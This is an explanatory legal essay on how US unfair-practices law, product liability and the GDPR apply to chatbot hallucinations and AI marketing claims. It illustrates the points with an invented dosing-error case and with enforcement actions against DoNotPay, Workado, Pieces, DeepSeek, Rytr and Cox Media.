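# Consumer protection law as a tool for overseeing language models

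## The three bodies of law and how each applies to a chatbot

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat the people who buy and use their products. Most of it is decades older than chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. These chatbots run on large language models, software that has learned from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to come next. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are true. A false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination, and every widely used model still produces some.

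ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when hardly any legislature had written rules for such products. Regulators, the attorneys general of US states and people who say a chatbot hurt them have since turned to laws that already existed. Three bodies of law carry most of these cases:

- **Unfair and deceptive practices law** lets a public authority sue businesses for misleading consumers or causing them unjustified harm. The main federal provision in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and every state has a statute of its own.
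- **Product liability law** lets an injured person sue the maker of the product that caused the injury.
- **Data protection law** governs the use of information about identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the version that matters most here.

An invented case shows how differently the three bodies of law work. Anna has been prescribed methotrexate, which patients take once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. She has lost the leaflet, so she asks a chatbot how often to take her tablets. The chatbot tells her to take them once a day and falsely adds that Dr. Elena Brandt, a practising rheumatologist, recommends this. Anna follows the advice for nine days and ends up in hospital. The company advertises its chatbot as a source of dependable health answers. Its terms of service, which Anna never opened, include a warning that answers may be wrong. The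 company sells the service in both Florida and Germany, so Anna and Dr. Brandt can live wherever the law under discussion applies.

### Deception

The federal ban is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. In December 1980, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, explained to two senators that Congress kept the wording general on purpose because any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date. That general wording is why a phrase from the 1930s can apply to chatbots. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and either is enough to make a practice unlawful.

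In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) reduced its past deception cases to three elements:

1. There is a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do with regard to a product or service.

A claim only has to be likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually deceived. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate small print might not correct a false headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly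 involve health or safety are material.

Sellers may use some puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Its limits are disputed for AI companies. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argued that the usual analysis applies without change to checkable claims, such as a claim that a system replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. He considered the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" to be puffery. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats a very similar line about "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" as part of a misleading sales campaign. Older FTC decisions give Florida some support. In 1978 the agency refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in a television antenna advertisement because the grossly exaggerated claims around it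 led buyers to take it more seriously.

Anna's case involves two statements that could be considered misleading, and the case for one is stronger than for the other. The first is the advertisement. "Dependable health answers" is an express claim about health, and the FTC requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim. If the company never measured how often its chatbot gets doses right, it has a legal problem whether or not Anna asked her question. The warning in the terms of service would probably not protect the company.

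The chatbot's answer could also be treated as the deceptive representation. The FTC's 1983 letter covers opinions that misrepresent their basis or the qualifications of the person who holds them, and a made-up recommendation from a rheumatologist fits that description well. But the letter is about sellers who describe what they sell. It is harder to call a sentence the chatbot company's representation when a model invents it in a single conversation, about a drug that another company makes. Sayyed also wants the FTC to distinguish hallucinations caused by the technology's limits from answers that a company has deliberately steered. A cautious enforcer would therefore base its case on the advertisement.

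### Unfairness, and Florida's wider version of it

Unfairness requires no false statement. Under the test that Congress wrote into Section 5 in 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if all of the following hold:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

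The FTC had explained each part in its 1980 letter. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but a small harm to a large number of people can also count. So can unwarranted risks to health and safety, and the letter gives the example of a company that distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let them reach small children. Emotional upset ordinarily does not count. The FTC expects people to avoid injury by comparing products and rejecting bad ones, but not by hiring experts to test everything first. When it weighs benefits against injury, it also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, such as weaker incentives to innovate.

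Anna's injury is clearly substantial. The company would argue that she could have avoided it by calling her pharmacist. Her side would answer that she had no means of spotting the error, and that the doctor's name gave her a reason to stop checking. The harder question would be whether the benefits outweigh the injury, which depends largely on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is "offering a chatbot that answers health questions", the company can weigh a very large number of useful answers against Anna's nine days. If it is "giving drug doses without an inexpensive check against a reference list", the company has much less benefit to cite. The FTC might also decline to act, since drugs have their own regulator and the FTC said in its 1980 letter that action may be inappropriate where a safety question belongs primarily to another agency.

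State statutes mostly copy Section 5, and some are broader. Florida's current statute, *Unlawful acts and practices* (Florida Senate, 2025), repeats the federal ban and also prohibits "unconscionable" acts. It directs courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts read Section 5. This causes little trouble for deception, because Florida courts have adopted the FTC's standard, according to Jimerson Firm (2017), a law practice in the state.

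Florida's test for unfairness differs a lot from the current federal one. Florida courts adopted an older federal formula, under which a practice is unfair if it "offends established public policy" and is also immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. That formula is based on criteria the FTC published in 1964, when it was regulating cigarette advertising. During the 1970s, the FTC used its unfairness power, as it later put it, to legislate against supposed violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC's 1980 letter made consumer injury the main consideration, and since 1994 the agency may treat public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it.

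The Supreme Court of Florida nevertheless restated the older definition of an unfair practice in *PNR, Inc. v. Beacon Property Management, Inc* (2003), by a majority of five to two. The law firm Carlton Fields has described how the state's courts have divided over the older and newer tests. The Florida Attorney General pleads both against OpenAI, which is sensible while the question is open.

The old formula is broader mainly because of the word "or". Once a practice offends public policy, the state needs to prove only one item from the list that follows, and that item doesn't have to be substantial injury. Nobody has to prove that consumers could not have protected themselves, or weigh the product's benefits. In Anna's case, Florida's lawyers could argue that a chatbot which sets doses is unscrupulous and offends the policy behind the state's ban on practising medicine without a licence.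 It is hard to predict whether a judge would agree, and companies have good reason to complain about that. The FTC never rested a case on the "unethical" criterion alone, and it found that truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy as well.

### Who enforces these statutes, and what they can get

Anna cannot sue under Section 5 because the federal act gives a right of action only to the FTC, as Federbush (1999) noted in *The Unexplored Territory of Unfairness*.

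The FTC has strong powers to gather evidence. According to its own summary (FTC, 2025), it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents, testify and answer questions in writing. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, even when it doesn't suspect a violation. It could therefore find out what the chatbot company knew about dosing errors before deciding whether to bring a case.

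If the FTC has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law, it can start a proceeding before an administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Companies can settle without admitting liability by signing a consent order, which binds their future conduct.

Money is where Section 5 is weak. A first violation of the general ban carries no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties in three situations:

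- A company violates an FTC order that already binds it.
- A company knowingly violates a specific FTC rule, or should have known that it was doing so.
- A company does something that the FTC has already held unlawful in a contested case against somebody else, with actual knowledge of that ruling.

Under the statute, if one chatbot maker signs a consent order about its health claims, the FTC cannot use that order to fine a rival that copies the claims the next day. Refunds are also hard to obtain. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the agency cannot get them through an injunction suit. It usually has to win its administrative case, wait for the appeals to end, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that sincerely overrated its chatbot might well avoid paying refunds.

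State attorneys general can often seek penalties more easily. Florida's attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, with no earlier order needed. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. For a product with millions of users, how a court counts violations could matter more than the penalty for each one.

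Consumers can sue under Florida's statute too, for actual damages and legal fees. They must prove a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. The statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so Anna could try to recover what she overpaid for her subscription but would need a different body of law to recover her hospital bill.

### Product liability

An injured person can sue a manufacturer on two main theories. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the maker owed her a duty of care, and that it harmed her by failing to meet that duty. Anna would try to show that the company tested the chatbot's medical answers too little or ignored warnings from its own staff. In strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, regardless of how careful the maker was.

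Arguments about defects in chatbots are nearly always about a design defect, which is a flaw in the design of the whole product line rather than a fault in one item, such as a cracked bottle. Courts use two tests for design defects. Some states apply only one, while others allow both.

A product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. A chatbot's maker can certainly foresee questions about medicines, but it is less clear what people expect of the answers. Many users are wary after years of news about hallucinations, which has the awkward result that a company can defend a well-known flaw more easily than an obscure one. It would help Anna that the company advertised its chatbot's answers as dependable.

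Under the **risk-benefit test**, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its usefulness, and the claimant typically has to point to a feasible safer design. Anna's lawyers could propose a program that checks every dose against a reference database before the answer appears, or one that blocks any recommendation in a named doctor's name unless the chatbot has retrieved a source for it. The company would point to the cost of these changes and to the patients who would lose correct answers if the filter were too strict. Because engineers can measure these effects, this test is more informative than the other one, but also more expensive to litigate.

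Anna could also claim failure to warn. A maker is liable if it knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately tell users about it. The sentence in the terms of service is a warning of sorts, but a court would consider whether it was adequate for a product that names drugs and doses, when the company could have placed a specific caution beside the answer. Anna would also have to show that a better warning would have made a difference. If she had swallowed the tablets with "check this with your pharmacist" on the screen, the claim would be hard to win.

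The company will first argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, so the law of defective products does not apply to it. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, reported that courts have begun to examine the particular feature being challenged instead of deciding whether software in general is a product. Courts also separate how a system works from what it writes. This distinction is a problem for Anna, because a wrong dose looks very much like content. She would have to base her claim on the missing check and on the design that allows invented endorsements. Defendants may also invoke the constitutional protection of free speech, or Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of content supplied by others.

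The injured person usually brings the suit, or the family does after a death. A state may also sue. The Florida Attorney General pleads negligence, design defect and failure to warn on the public's behalf, along with public nuisance, a claim of interference with rights the whole public shares. Claimants have no power to investigate before they sue, but once a case survives the first motions, they can demand evidence from the other side. Ulmer and colleagues wrote that a defendant may have to disclose design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, among other evidence, and they saw this as a serious burden even for companies that win. The remedy is mostly money, as compensation and sometimes as punitive damages.

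Product liability depends on an injury that has already happened. If Anna had noticed the mistake before taking her first tablet, she would have no product liability claim worth bringing, however many other people were getting the same answer. Dr. Brandt has no such claim in either case, because the chatbot has damaged her reputation, and in the United States she would have to rely on defamation law.

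### The GDPR

In Germany, Dr. Brandt has more to work with. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the European Union and process their personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. False information counts. The sentence "Dr. Brandt recommends daily tablets" is personal data about her, and several duties attach to it:

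- **A legal basis.** The company needs one of six grounds for using the data. For text that it collected from the internet to train a model, it will usually claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. Anna's messages about her arthritis are health data, and stricter conditions apply to those.
- **Transparency.** The company must tell people what it does with their data. In principle this includes people who never used the service, such as Dr. Brandt, though there is an exception where informing each of them would take disproportionate effort.
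- **Accuracy.** Personal data must be accurate, and the company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong in light of the purpose for which it uses them.
- **Correction.** Dr. Brandt can demand that the company put false data about her right.
- **Erasure.** She can demand deletion on certain grounds, for instance that the company had no legal basis. There are exceptions, one of them for freedom of expression.

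The drafters of these rules had databases in mind, so the rules fit language models poorly. A hospital can correct a wrong date of birth by editing the patient's record, but a model has no entry for Dr. Brandt to edit. It has billions of numerical settings that together make some sentences more likely than others, and it may produce the false endorsement in one conversation and not in the next. The company can filter her name out of answers or train the model further, but it is hard to prove that the error is gone. The company can also argue that the system exists to generate plausible text and so should not be held to the standard of a register, but that argument is hard to reconcile with an advertisement for dependable health answers.

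The GDPR does very little about the mistake that put Anna in hospital. Its duty of accuracy covers data about people, and the false statement "Methotrexate is a daily drug" is about a medicine. Her lawyers could argue that advice on her own treatment relates to her, but the regulation would still be a roundabout way to deal with a dosing error.

Each EU country has a data protection authority that enforces the regulation, and anyone can complain to it about the use of their data. An authority can demand information, enter premises and access the company's data and equipment. It can order corrections or deletion, and it can ban a use of data temporarily or permanently. For breaches of the basic principles, including accuracy, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, even for a first offence. An authority can act even if nobody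 was injured. The company must also be able to show that it complies, whereas under Section 5 the FTC must prove that a company broke the law.

Dr. Brandt can also go to court herself and claim compensation for financial loss or for harm such as distress. She has to show that she suffered some damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the regulation does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

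## False accuracy claims: DoNotPay, Workado, Pieces and DeepSeek

Deception is easiest to prove when a company has advertised something measurable. The authority can ask for the tests behind the claim and check whether they support it, without having to explain how a language model works. Anna's chatbot company could face a case like this over its "dependable health answers". The real cases so far have all ended in settlements or binding promises, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

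### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold a subscription, at one time for $36 every two months, that offered help with parking tickets, demand letters, small claims suits and other legal tasks. The company advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the service asked users for very little information. A user who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident, and the service gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings to anything they added at the end. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay also claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. Its site also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with glowing praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a platform for young people.

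The FTC interpreted "robot lawyer", together with the rest of DoNotPay's advertising, as claiming that the software applied the relevant law to each customer's facts and accounted for pitfalls such as deadlines for suing. Those claims can be tested, whereas DoNotPay might have called the phrase alone puffery because it gives no figure. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested the claims, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents, and that it had hired no lawyers to do so. The complaint charged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Lack of substantiation is the easiest of these to prove, because the FTC only has to show that the company had no good evidence for its claims, not that the documents were bad.

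DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000, about what 900 subscribers would have paid in a year at the price above, and to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that a product performs a professional service, including legal, medical or accounting work, unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

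DoNotPay could face civil penalties if it breaches the order. This matters because the complaint says that its chief executive promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 to stop using the "robot lawyer" line, and that the company kept using it.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay case, though he opposed the FTC's case against the writing service Rytr that same month. In a statement printed with the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he wrote that the agency was holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply to every industry, and that "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone." His view of the limits on the FTC's authority matters because he later became its chairman.

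### Workado

The FTC's case against Workado concerned a numerical accuracy claim. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98.3 percent accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's complaint, Workado's detector used a free model from the internet that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose, but the company never tested the detector on that kind of text. It took its 98.3 percent accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the best accuracy was 74.5 percent and the model recognized only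 53.2 percent of AI-written passages.

The 74.5 percent accuracy figure covers human and AI text together, while the 53.2 percent figure covers AI text alone. If both came from one test with equal amounts of each kind of text, the model must have correctly identified about 96 percent of the human text, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A detector with those rates rarely mislabels human writing as AI-generated but misses nearly half of AI text.

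The FTC's April 2025 announcement nevertheless gave 53 percent as the tool's accuracy on general content, and the complaint compared its performance on AI-written marketing text to a coin toss. But a coin would also have flagged half of the human text. The FTC was careless about what its percentage measured, though this didn't change the result, since 74.5 percent is still far below 98.3 percent.

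The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. Workado paid nothing. It must have evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) lists the records it has to keep:

- the test data and where they came from
- any steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the uses that customers will make of the product
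- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results

Engineers would recognize this list as ordinary good practice. The third item would probably have prevented the 98.3 percent claim, because it is hard to explain in writing why research abstracts represent marketing copy. The list doesn't bind other sellers of detectors, but it strongly suggests what the FTC expects of them.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

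Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, and said it had generated more than a million summaries. It later advertised a rate below 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000.

The Texas Attorney General alleged that the later figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending the company patient data in real time. This allegation is more tentative than the one against Workado, where the FTC could quote the model developers' own results. Pieces settled in September 2024 and denied wrongdoing.

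It takes a lot of evidence to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose a company picks *n* summaries at random, has experts check them, and finds no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs a sample so large that software with exactly that rate would pass by luck at most 5 percent of the time:

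(1 − 0.00001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is about 299,600. For small rates, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean checks is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to check and label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. The table applies that figure to the claims Pieces made, and to the 1-in-a-million rate that its chief executive said in 2023 the company was on track to reach.

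| Summaries checked with no severe error | Rate this supports | Time at 92 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 3% | 153 hours |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% (claimed in 2023) | 4,600 hours |
| 300,000 | below 0.001% (claimed later) | 460,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.0001% (the stated goal) | 4.6 million hours |

The work in the third row would occupy about 230 people full time for a year. Reviewers who look only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes a summary they would need 25,000 hours. If they find a single severe error, the company needs a sample of about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim. If they overlook half of the severe errors, it needs about 600,000 summaries in which they find no severe errors.

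Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A company with that many summaries to check could save money by counting only the errors that doctors report, but it would miss the errors doctors don't notice, which are the most likely to reach a patient.

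### What counts as a severe error

Sample size is only part of the problem, because the company also decides which errors to count. Stanford University (2026) described feedback on 100 hospital summaries from a different AI tool. The feedback identified omissions in 25 percent of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent, and nobody reported severe harm. From the same 100 summaries, a seller could advertise a 20 percent inaccuracy rate, a 2 percent hallucination rate or no reported severe harm. All three claims would describe the sample accurately, but finding no cases in 100 summaries supports only the claim that the true rate is below 3 percent.

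Omissions are especially easy to miss in a "hallucination rate." A summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy might contain no false statements, so the rate could exclude an error that kills someone. A company that counts errors per sentence will also report a much lower rate than one that counts them per summary.

Experts also disagree about how severe an error is. In the Stanford feedback, one physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it failed to mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk. One such disagreement in 100 summaries is a thousand times the error rate Pieces advertised. At 1 in 100,000, the measured error rate could easily depend more on who grades the summaries than on the software.

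In its defence, Pieces told the HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its rate accurately under an independently developed classification of severity, and that no industry-wide classification existed. Vendors do seem to write their own classifications. Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes, grades unsupported statements as major, moderate or minimal under internal guidelines. A hospital therefore can't safely compare one company's "severe" rate with another's "major" rate. The lack of a shared definition is also a good argument for Texas, because a buyer can't know what a rate means unless the seller explains it.

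The settlement mostly requires disclosure. For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about limitations it knows of or could reasonably discover, including risks to patients. Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

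The disclosure option seems better than the audit option because a hospital that knows the definition and the sample size can do the arithmetic above itself. If it knew only that an audit was favourable, it would have to trust the auditor's choices.

### DeepSeek and the duty to warn in Italy

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations. The case did not depend on any accuracy figure. DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice that users were dealing with an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only", according to Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Its terms and conditions were available only in English.

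This kind of case is easier to bring in one respect, since nobody has to measure how often DeepSeek's model is wrong.

The Italian Competition Authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments in December 2025 and closed the case. It announced the result on 30 April 2026, together with similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI. As PPC Land reported in *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), the authority imposed no fines and did not find that any of the three companies had broken the law. However, the commitments are binding, and the companies risk fines if they break them.

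All three companies agreed to put permanent disclaimers in their chatbots and to explain the risk better on their websites and apps, according to Reuters. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms into Italian and to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* observed that the authority seemed to appreciate the technical measures. That is understandable, because a case about disclosure would normally lead only to more disclosure. However, a promise to invest is much easier to keep than a promise to reach a particular error rate.

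The disclaimers would have helped Anna, but perhaps not much. If the same disclaimer appears under every answer, including the correct ones, she can't tell from it that the methotrexate dose is the one to check.

### Cox Media and the FTC's recent orders

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI claims. It approved the DoNotPay order 5–0 under Chair Lina Khan, and the Workado order unanimously under Ferguson. In August 2026 it finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms 2–0, with three seats vacant, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

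The three firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and target local advertisements accordingly, and that those people had opted in. The FTC alleged that both claims were false. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, almost five times what DoNotPay paid.

This case was easier than the one against Workado, whose detector at least existed and worked some of the time. The FTC alleged that the listening advertised as part of Active Listening did not happen at all. It also said that the firms would have broken the law even if the service had worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026). The orders show that the FTC is still willing to act against exaggerated AI claims, but they add little to what the DoNotPay and Workado cases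 had established about how much testing a real product needs.

### Companies that claim nothing measurable

A company can avoid most of these problems by claiming less. Workado's order does not require it to improve its detector or take it off the market. In the email it had to send to customers, Workado said it had stopped making the 98 percent claim and hoped they would keep using the tool "as a guide". Workado could sell a detector that misses half of all AI text without violating the order, provided it doesn't mislead anyone about it.

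This gives companies an incentive to avoid testing their products and making specific claims. A chatbot company that measures its dosing errors and publishes the rate gives the authority a number to check, while a rival that never runs the test and calls its product "your everyday assistant" gives it almost nothing. The FTC did turn "robot lawyer" into a list of testable claims, but DoNotPay had made that easier by also promising "ironclad" letters and legal expertise. It would be much harder to argue that "everyday assistant" implies anything about the accuracy of methotrexate doses.

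Hospitals want accuracy figures before they buy, so a vendor that refused to give any would probably lose sales to one that provided them. Pieces even guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract. People who use free chatbots have no such bargaining power. Vendors can more easily avoid making accuracy claims to these users, so the duty to have evidence for such claims protects them less than it protects hospitals.

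The authority can still argue, as Italy did, that a company left out something users needed to know. That argument works for hallucinations because everyone in the industry knows about them, but it is harder to make about a risk that nobody has measured. In Workado's case, the FTC could quote results that the Norwegian students had put online. Without those results, it could still have said that Workado lacked evidence for its claim of 98.3 percent accuracy, but it would have had to run its own tests to say how well the detector worked.

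## The Federal Trade Commission on what models write: the Rytr order and the 2026 proposal

The FTC cases discussed so far all concern what companies said about their products. A company can resolve such a case by testing or dropping its claims, without changing what its model writes. The FTC has twice tried to use Section 5 against what models write. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose software could produce customer reviews on demand, but it withdrew the order a year later. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could break the law by steering its model's answers towards an aim that users don't know about.

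### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sells subscriptions to AI writing tools, one of which wrote customer reviews and testimonials. A subscriber typed in very little and got back a detailed review that sounded as if a real customer had written it. According to the complaint the FTC published in September 2024, some subscribers had generated reviews in bulk. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the case, puts the number at hundreds or even thousands. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, puts it at tens of thousands, sometimes in a single month.

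The FTC did not accuse Rytr of misleading its own subscribers. It relied on two other theories:

- **Means and instrumentalities.** A business that gives others the means to mislead the public violates Section 5 itself. The deceivers would be subscribers who posted fake reviews, and Rytr would be liable as their supplier.
- **Unfairness.** The service was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", in the words that Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes. The FTC alleged that the tool had almost no legitimate use, so there was hardly any benefit to weigh against the injury.

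Rytr settled, and the consent order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The ban made no exception for customers who wanted help with an honest review. But it would probably not have applied to a general chatbot that writes a review when somebody asks for one, which suggests that the ban would have done little about fake reviews overall.

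Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson wrote that the theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use all of these to produce a false advertisement. The comparison is only partly fair, because a model, unlike a pencil, has to make up most of the details when it turns a few words into a detailed review. But the subscriber can correct those details before posting anything, and the FTC acknowledged in its complaint that the tool could supply an editable first draft.

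### Why the FTC withdrew the order

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first the FTC cancelled, in December 2025. By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted 2–0. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order.

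The withdrawal order lists three situations in which courts and the FTC have held a supplier liable for its customers' deception, and finds that the complaint fitted none of them:

1. The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers pass on. Rytr provided only the tool, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had created and used even one false review.
2. The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's had honest uses.
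3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The complaint mentioned the heavy users but did not allege that Rytr knew what they did with the reviews, or that they had published any.

The commissioners rejected the unfairness claim for similar reasons. The complaint had not shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury, and it offered no evidence for its statement that the tool was practically useless to honest people.

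The lack of a published fake review is a serious weakness in the FTC's case. The agency can demand a company's records, and it could have searched shopping sites for text generated by Rytr. The commissioners' reasoning about knowledge is less convincing. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge, and it is hard to imagine an honest customer who needs a thousand reviews. A marketing agency might want drafts for many clients, but Rytr could have asked customers why they needed so many.

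These reasons mostly concern what the complaint left out, so the theory remains available for a better-documented case. If a company saw an account posting fake reviews and kept serving it, the third situation would apply. However, the doctrine only covers customers who violate Section 5, so it would be of little use against a company whose model helped somebody build a weapon.

### Executive Order 14365 and the proposal

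Eleven days before the FTC withdrew the Rytr order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national AI policy in place of differing state laws. Section 7 of the executive order directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement about state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The statement had to explain when the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts (overrides) such laws, which presupposes that it sometimes does.

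The president gave the FTC 90 days, but it took more than six months to publish a draft. On July 1, 2026, again by a vote of 2–0, it released the nine-page *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not seem to have finalised it or relied on it in a case. The agency's orders against Cox Media and its partners, finalised that August, are based on ordinary false advertising.

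The argument in the draft goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies have told the public, in so many words or by implication, that their systems aim at "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". The FTC cites marketing such as Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers believe this. The FTC cites a figure from Anthropic, by way of a *Forbes* column, that users accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time.
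3. A company defeats that expectation if it designs its system to put some other aim first and doesn't say so. The main example is a developer that secretly trains its model to answer factual questions in a way that corrects what the developer regards as "historical injustices".
4. Users are then likely to be wrong about something that matters to them, so the practice is deceptive. The company's motive makes no difference. It may want to promote its own politics, calm a public controversy or comply with a state law.

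The FTC's theory is most persuasive in cases that don't involve politics. Suppose a drug maker pays the company behind Anna's chatbot to train the model to favour one arthritis drug. Everything the chatbot tells Anna about the drug is true, but it doesn't mention the payment, which she would want to know about. The accuracy cases would not help her if the company never advertised an accuracy figure. Under the FTC's theory, she has a good argument that the company deceived her. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and criticised most of the draft, agreed that hidden design aims are a consumer protection problem and that a company's motive is no defence.

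The theory would also make it harder for a company to protect itself by avoiding measurable claims. The phrase "Your everyday assistant" suggests that the assistant works for the user, even though it implies no error rate. The FTC might not have to judge the model's answers, because an internal instruction to favour a sponsor's drug would be much better evidence than even a large sample of conversations.

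### Ordinary errors and hidden aims

The draft exempts hallucinations as a limitation of the technology, so it would not cover Anna's wrong methotrexate dose or the invented recommendation from Dr. Brandt. This is a sensible starting point, because otherwise every chatbot on the market would count as deceptive.

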